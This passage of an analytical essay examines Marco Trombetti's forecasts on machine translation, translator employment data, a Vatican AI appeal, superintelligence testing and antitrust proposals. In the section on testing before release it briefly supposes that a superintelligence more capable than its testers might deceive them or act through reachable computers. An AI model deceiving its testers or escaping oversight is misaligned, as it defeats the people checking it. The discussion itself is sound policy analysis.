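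Airbnb shows how the condition can fail, because the latent demand that cheap MT revealed there went almost entirely to machines. Trombetti says the 1% left to people is still one of the largest contracts in the industry. But if a customer's total volume grows a hundredfold and people handle 1% of it, they translate only as many words as before, and they work fewer hours if each word takes less time.

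He has since explained in more detail where the human work will come from. In Crowdin's *Why AI Still Needs Us with Marco Trombetti*, he says that average translation quality is falling only because companies now translate so much text they used to ignore. Companies put the savings into their most important text, such as app interfaces and marketing copy. A slogan like "Just Do It" still needs cultural research and a human writer, while a customer review may be more believable with its flaws intact. Languages such as Swahili also need human translators to produce the data that machines lack.

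The 2022 announcement contained a similar idea. As raw MT improved, two rounds of review could cut errors from 10 per thousand words to 2 for the same money. Customers who choose this spend their savings on quality, so translators keep their hours. Some customers will choose it, but the Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to drop post-editing because they are satisfied with the raw output.

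### Jobs and income

The most careful study of employment supports the pessimists. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app, and found that translator employment did worse where people used it more. Places that use Google Translate a lot may differ in other ways, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable (a factor that should affect translators' jobs only through the use of Google Translate) and ran placebo tests, which look for the same effect where there should be none, and the result held.

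Frey estimates the effect at about 28,000 fewer new jobs for translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2023 than he would otherwise have expected. The loss is easy to miss because it is mostly jobs that were never created. In June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs" had not arrived.

By June 2026 translators' situation was worse. According to the Financial Times, the number of US translators had fallen markedly in five years, and their share of all employment was almost 20% below its peak. For the first time, their typical wages were consistently below the average for the whole economy. These figures cover only employees. For freelancers, the newspaper reports that new translation projects on online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, citing the Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index, which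 measures activity on those marketplaces.

Comparing translators with other freelancers helps test whether ChatGPT's release reduced translators' work and earnings. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* summarises research that treated the release as a natural experiment. Translators completed fewer tasks and earned less afterwards, while web developers completed more and earned more. The review also notes that translators' earnings on freelance platforms fell without much change in prices, which suggests they lost income mainly because they had less work.

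Translators themselves report the same pressures:

- **Quebec.** Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of the province's professional association in November and December 2025. Of 197 who answered the question, 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, 52.8% were not and the rest were undecided. Many said they had lost work and that their work had shifted towards post-editing.
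- **Europe.** In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), which had answers from 654 independent professionals, almost one in four was considering giving up freelancing. Three out of four companies thought the change in their industry was structural.
- **United Kingdom.** Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* reports that 36% of translators in a Society of Authors survey had lost work to generative AI and 43% had lost income.

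None of these surveys used a random sample, and people with a grievance are more likely to reply. Only 175 of about 2,750 members in Quebec finished the questionnaire, which took around 40 minutes. ELIS Research warns that its data reflect opinions and the mood of the market. The British survey drew 787 responses from authors of all kinds, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), so its percentages for translators are based on a smaller group.

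The Quebec results are still the most relevant to Trombetti's forecast, because most respondents translate from English into French, two of the languages in which he expects machines to catch up first. The largest group of respondents, 44%, had mixed feelings about AI, and slightly more were positive than negative. Respondents most often adapted by specialising and getting more training.

### A bigger industry

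Trombetti told Slator that the industry would probably get bigger. It may do so without translators benefiting. According to Frey's figures, US translation revenue rose from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, while machine translation held back jobs. That is about 1.1% a year, less than inflation over the period.

EUbusiness' *Why Europe's AI translation boom still needs a human in the loop* cites an estimate by the research firm Mordor Intelligence that the global language services market was worth $71.8 billion in 2025 and will exceed $93 billion by 2030. Such estimates are rough, and this one covers more than translation. It implies growth of about 30% in five years. If the volume of professional translation grew tenfold within that market, revenue per word would have to fall by roughly 87%. In May 2025, Translated (2025) nevertheless repeated its optimism, saying Trombetti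 had spoken on the BBC about the "vast, growing demand for translation".

Growth has been uneven across the industry. ELIS Research says the downturn hits small companies and freelancers hard and large international companies less, while companies focused on interpreting and audiovisual work are reported to be thriving. Čermoch's subtitling rates show that thriving companies do not always pay their translators well.

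Cultural mediation is harder to test, because no figures isolate it. If companies were hiring many more people to mediate between cultures, they would presumably ask for more language skills. But Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that in the places where people used MT most, demand fell for all the languages they studied, including Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Frey adds that the decline was milder in IT and engineering, perhaps because people in those jobs need languages for complicated conversations. This is consistent with some demand for the work Trombetti has in mind, but not with anything close to a tenfold increase.

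### Will machines replace translators?

Translated wrote in 2022, "Machines won't ever replace humans." A year later Trombetti told the Chamber of Deputies that by 2030 almost none of his translators would be able to improve on the machine in the main languages. In the summer of 2026 he told Pulse 2.0 that he was "not interested in automating translators out of work" and wanted to design systems in which people "remain essential to the architecture".

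These statements are consistent if machines take over one task and translators move to others. A professional who no longer corrects product descriptions could write slogans, work in a language with little data or advise a company on a foreign market. Trombetti made a similar point at the end of his testimony, saying that AI would not replace people but other people who used it better would. In the 2026 statement he also describes what he wants, and he can be sincere about that even if his customers decide to pay for less human work.

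They conflict when it comes to correcting translations in the main languages. The symbiosis loop depends on professionals who can improve the machine's suggestions. If almost none of them can, their corrections improve the machine very little, and they are no longer essential to that part of the system. Trombetti told Slator that machines would translate everything first and that translators would then help them improve. That still requires people who can find mistakes. Such people may exist, since rare and difficult sentences will need correction for longer than average ones, but this would be work for a few specialists. If the forecast is right, "won't ever replace" does not hold for someone who translates ordinary business text from English into French.

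### Wealth from energy

Trombetti expects the singularity to change how people create wealth, as well as translation. He told MultiLingual that people now create wealth with their time, but that after the singularity it will depend on how much energy they can put into machines. An hour of a linguist's work would then produce billions of words instead of 500, because the machine would apply what it had learned from the linguist everywhere.

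If he is right, whoever controls energy could control much of the economy, and people who live by selling their time would need another source of income. A universal income, paid to everyone whether or not they work, is an obvious option, but a government would have to tax the new wealth and share it out. Energy suppliers would gain this power only if energy is the scarce resource, rather than chips, data or the models themselves.

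Translation is a poor example of the change Trombetti describes. He told Slator that MT cost tens of dollars per megabyte of text and human translation 10 to 20 cents per word. A megabyte of English is about 170,000 words, which would cost $17,000 to $34,000 at the human rate. Even if power companies received all the money spent on MT, they would get a tiny fraction of what translators used to earn. Customers save nearly all the rest. He also told the deputies that translation would become practically free, in which case it could make energy suppliers rich only if people used it in vast quantities.

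The linguist whose hour of work produces billions of words has the more immediate problem of getting paid for them. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* uses the term "data dispossession" for the way platforms collect ever more of translators' data to improve automation. To share in the wealth Trombetti describes, translators would need something like a royalty each time the machine reused what they had taught it. Under the pricing he described to Slator, they receive a discounted rate per word, paid once.

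## Human control, superintelligence and monopoly, 2024 to 2026

In *Evolving Doors*, an essay for Translated's research centre, Imminent, Trombetti considers who directs machines that learn a linguist's skill. The essay is undated but probably from late 2024 or early 2025.

Trombetti argues that no physical law limits intelligence to the human level. This is hard to dispute, since a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and a computer has neither limit. He expects machines to develop some abilities that people cannot copy or even understand. He compares these machines to humanoid robots, which engineers shaped like people to suit existing factories. Once robots take other shapes, the factories will change too, and he expects a new kind of intelligence to change society in the same way. He writes that if people want to govern the results, they must give superintelligence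 (AI that surpasses human intelligence) a "super-alignment" with the values they consider inalienable.

Super-alignment is a goal, and Trombetti does not describe a method for reaching it. If people cannot understand what a machine is doing, it's unclear how they would check that it shares their values. They would also have to agree on those values, which another part of the essay makes harder.

Trombetti says English makes up between 70% and 95% of the text used to train large language models, with Meta's Llama 3 at the top of that range. He fears that AI's culture will be "fundamentally American", and that with o1 even its style of reasoning will be American. In his account, a model translates by placing the original in a conceptual space and producing the new text from there. If that space is American, a Japanese sentence translated into Italian passes through American concepts. He says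 Translated invested heavily in building other cultures into Lara, but he gives no test of whether this worked.

Trombetti's figures show that English dominates, but they don't establish that the reasoning is American, because English text also includes Indian newspapers and British court judgments. That would take a comparison of how models and people from several countries tackle the same problems, and he cites none.

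### Ten per cent human

In the essay, Trombetti also imagines a future in which people and their prompts account for 10% of knowledge production and machines for the rest. A text would then count as human, and people would be responsible for it, if they generated at least 10% of it. He offers this proposal as a starting point and says the subject needs much more work.

If the rule is applied by word count and the prompt counts as the human share, people could escape responsibility by asking for longer articles. A 50-word prompt that produces a 400-word article makes the whole 11% human, so somebody is responsible. If the machine writes 500 words from the same prompt, the human share drops to 9% and the text no longer counts as human.

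The rule would also misclassify a lot of post-editing. At the 2022 rate of about 50 errors per thousand words, a translator who checked every sentence and changed one word per error would write only 5% of the final text. It therefore seems better to judge responsibility by who approved a text than by who typed it.

At the end of *Evolving Doors*, Trombetti calls languages "exceptionally inefficient tools for conveying thought" and suggests that brain implants might one day pass ideas directly between people. Translations would become "knowledge maps" that suit each recipient's interests, education and culture. He says Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, demonstrated that information is lost when ideas are put into language and decoded. Language may well lose part of a thought, but that is not what Shannon proved. He proved that, within certain limits, a message can survive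 both compression and a noisy line almost without error. Ownership of a system that produces knowledge maps would matter, because whoever adapts each message to each reader can influence what readers believe.

### The appeal to the Pope

In September 2025 Trombetti helped draft *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Pope Leo XIV, world leaders and "all People of Good Will". According to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025), the occasion was the World Meeting on Human Fraternity in Rome, promoted by St Peter's Basilica and two other organisations.

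Translated (2025) lists Trombetti in the working group with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Father Paolo Benanti, who had advised Pope Francis on AI. Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025) confirms all of these names except Benanti's. LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), a newsletter account by another member, reports that Benanti also attended and that Hinton followed online. A copy of the appeal titled *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) has the fullest list, with 18 drafters.

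| Subject | What the drafters ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | No development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and clear and broad public consent | Who decides that the consensus and consent exist |
| Legal personhood | AI systems stay objects in law, without rights; people and institutions keep the liability | How developers, sellers and users divide it |
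| Monopoly | Nobody should monopolise AI's economic, medical, scientific and social benefits | How large a share is too large |
| Treaty | Binding red lines and an independent oversight body with enforcement powers | What happens to states that refuse to join |

According to LeggeZero, the ban on personhood is meant to stop companies and politicians from using a machine to avoid responsibility when it causes harm. The ban also makes Trombetti's 10% rule unnecessary, at least for liability, because somebody remains answerable however little of a text people wrote. The newsletter's model for the oversight body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, with inspectors visiting large AI laboratories. The drafters also want to keep AI from making life-or-death decisions and to protect a right to live without AI.

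The text is a compromise among people who disagreed. LeggeZero describes heated discussions and arguments over commas. The investor Conny Boersch writes in *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican* that he does not support every recommendation without reservation and was probably the most pragmatic voice on some questions. So Trombetti's name on the list does not show that he agrees with every line.

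Trombetti's own statement in Translated's announcement was about translation: "There is no mutual understanding without translation." He added that AI could be a giant step towards it. The company quoted the drafters on AI's opportunities but did not mention their condition on superintelligence.

### Testing before release

Trombetti did take up that condition in his own name in *The Dawn of Experience in AI*, where he writes that nobody should release superintelligence without rigorous testing, extensive scientific consensus on method, and "broad, informed, and deliberate acceptance among the public". This second Imminent essay is also undated, but it probably dates from late 2025 or early 2026, because it appears with the centre's 2026 report and he mentions the Catholic Church's interest in documents he helped write.

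The appeal would stop companies from developing superintelligence until they meet its conditions, while Trombetti's wording would only stop them from releasing it. The difference may be accidental, but it matters because under his version a company could still build a superintelligence in its laboratory, and would have to build one to test it. A machine more capable than its testers might deceive them, or act through any computers it could reach, before anyone decided to release it. The appeal has the opposite problem, since scientists would have to agree that a superintelligence is safe before anyone had built one, and so would need to extrapolate from weaker systems.

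Trombetti models testing on the aviation and pharmaceutical industries, which check new products before sale without, in his view, stifling innovation. Unlike a pill, though, the machines he describes in the essay change after approval, because they act in the world, learn from what happens and remember it. A regulator that approved one in January might know little about it by June. The appeal deals with this better because it calls for independent testing both before deployment and throughout a system's life.

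### Two antitrust rules

Continual learning is also why Trombetti fears "the greatest monopoly in history". A company whose AI improves with every interaction attracts more users, who teach it more. He thinks such a company would expand beyond adjacent markets and eventually take over everything. His symbiosis with translators relies on the same mechanism, on a much smaller scale.

He proposes two rules:

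- A company that creates foundation models may not make application models.
- Nobody may hold more than 25% of the market for foundation models.

The separation has precedents. European law, for example, limits how far one company can both run an electricity grid and sell power over it, because the grid's owner could favour its own sales. A foundation-model maker has a similar temptation when its customers are also its competitors.

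The line is hard to draw. Google makes both Gemini and Google Translate, so on a plain reading of the rule it would have to give one up. But Gemini can translate well without a specialised version, so the rule would change little unless regulators also stopped model makers from selling directly to the public. Trombetti does not say whether he wants that.

The cap guarantees at least four suppliers, which is not many. Four firms with 25% each would score 2,500 on the usual index of concentration, the sum of the squared percentage shares. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Trombetti leaves open whether to measure the market by revenue, users or computing, and how to count a free model that anyone can run. A company at the limit would have to turn customers away or sell part of its business, even if it had reached the limit by making the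 best model.

### What Translated stands to gain

The separation rule would restrict several of Trombetti's competitors. Lara competes with Google Translate and with general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI. If regulators classed Lara as an application model, Translated could keep selling it while those companies faced restrictions. His fund, Pi Campus, invests mostly in young AI companies, and any that build applications would also benefit.

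But the rule could also hurt him. He told Pulse 2.0 that most translation companies buy their AI from Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, and said of Translated, "We build ours." If leading DVPS made Translated a foundation-model maker, the company would have to choose between that work and Lara. A consortium of research institutions might be exempt, but the rule as he states it has no such exception.

His views on European policy overlap with his business too. Lara Translate's *Trombetti at Focus Europe*, a summary on a site belonging to his company, gives his argument that Europe should stop being the referee of AI and become "the game". It refers to his 26 years at Translated, which suggests 2025. By importing American or Chinese systems, he argues, Europe also imports their makers' values. He wants five things from Europe:

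- computing infrastructure that everyone can use
- good data under clear rules
- open models, especially where AI affects fundamental rights
- public purchasing that rewards quality and transparency
- a measure of success based on social value instead of the number of users

Trombetti does not oppose regulation, and thinks Europe's skill at it could become an advantage if combined with investment and political courage. He also raises the idea of data centres in Greenland powered by hydroelectricity.

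Translated could benefit from most of this list. MultiLingual reports that Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, already funds DVPS, though Translated is only one of many participants. Public computing would help a European model maker, and public purchasing would help a supplier to public institutions. Boersch similarly argues that Europe regulates while the United States and China invest, but he is a technology investor and hardly neutral. The case for European investment may still be good, but it needs support from people who would not receive the money.

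### Humans in the loop

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person reviews or approves what an AI system does. In *The Dawn of Experience in AI*, Trombetti calls this a "now archaic idea" and prefers alignment that takes all of humanity as its reference point. Yet in the summer of 2026 he told Pulse 2.0 that he wanted systems in which people "remain essential to the architecture".

The essay is about machines that act on sensor data, perhaps too quickly for anyone to approve each movement, while in the interview he was talking about translators. He may also be objecting to a particular kind of job. According to Lara Translate, he believes that a translator who ends up "passively supervising a machine" gets no satisfaction from the work, even at triple the pay. On this reading, people should set the machine's purpose and do the creative work, and only the routine checking is out of date.

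That reading is coherent, but Translated's adaptive systems depend on professionals who correct individual sentences, and those professionals are humans in the loop by any ordinary definition.

Alignment with humanity also cannot replace review in the cases of most concern in the appeal, which would forbid AI to make life-or-death decisions in war, policing, health care and the courts. A person would then have to make each of those decisions. Humanity as a whole cannot look at a patient's scan and overrule the software, and people disagree about values anyway. The appeal therefore requires the archaic idea, at least in those fields.

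### An AI that nobody can switch off

Trombetti proposes "plural AI" as an alternative to monopoly, with many models that reflect different cultures and people who produce models as well as use them. Each person would train a model in their own setting, using knowledge that stays under their control. He compares the result to the internet, a resource that everyone shares.

Trombetti accepts a drawback of having many producers, which is that nobody would have "a single button that can switch everything off". He sees a greater risk in one centre of power holding such a button and pressing it in its own interests. With many producers, others would at least be able to resist.

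This can fit the appeal's demand for human control if control means that somebody can stop each system. Nobody can switch off every car in the world, but each driver can stop their own. Superintelligence is a harder case because a single failure might be catastrophic.

Spreading power over AI among many producers protects against abuse by one owner, but it makes everyone depend on the least careful producer. If each maker of powerful AI independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of releasing something disastrous, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 0.4% a year with four makers and about 63% with a thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, and most small producers could not build anything so dangerous. Trombetti compares the danger of a missing off switch with the danger of a misused one, but does not discuss how the first danger grows with the number of producers.

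The treaty is also awkward for him because an oversight body that could halt work in every laboratory would itself be a centre of power, and his essay gives grounds for distrusting it. A treaty body answerable to many states might be safer than a company, but he doesn't make that argument.

Trombetti's antitrust rules suggest a possible compromise, in which inspectors would closely watch a handful of foundation-model makers while thousands of other companies built applications on their models. This would work only if the makers could withdraw a dangerous model, but he favours open models. Openness is a bigger obstacle to control than the number of companies, because neither the maker nor an inspector can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded it.

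The Vatican has since moved further towards supporting public control of AI. Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, came out on 25 May 2026 (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Presenting it, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and compared this to the Church's work for nuclear disarmament. He said that every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control".

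Boersch wrote that the working group would meet again on 15 July, for three days on AI and nuclear risk. According to Independent Catholic News, the July assembly at Castel Gandolfo was to end with a Rome Declaration on AI, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. The Sunday Examiner covered the assembly in *Nobel Laureates convene at Castel Gandolfo to address AI and nuclear threats* (2026). It is not clear whether Trombetti attended or signed, and he seems not to have commented publicly on the encyclical. In his Pulse 2.0 interview, after both events, he described the Vatican as a partner for which Translated interprets Mass at St Peter's into 60 languages.
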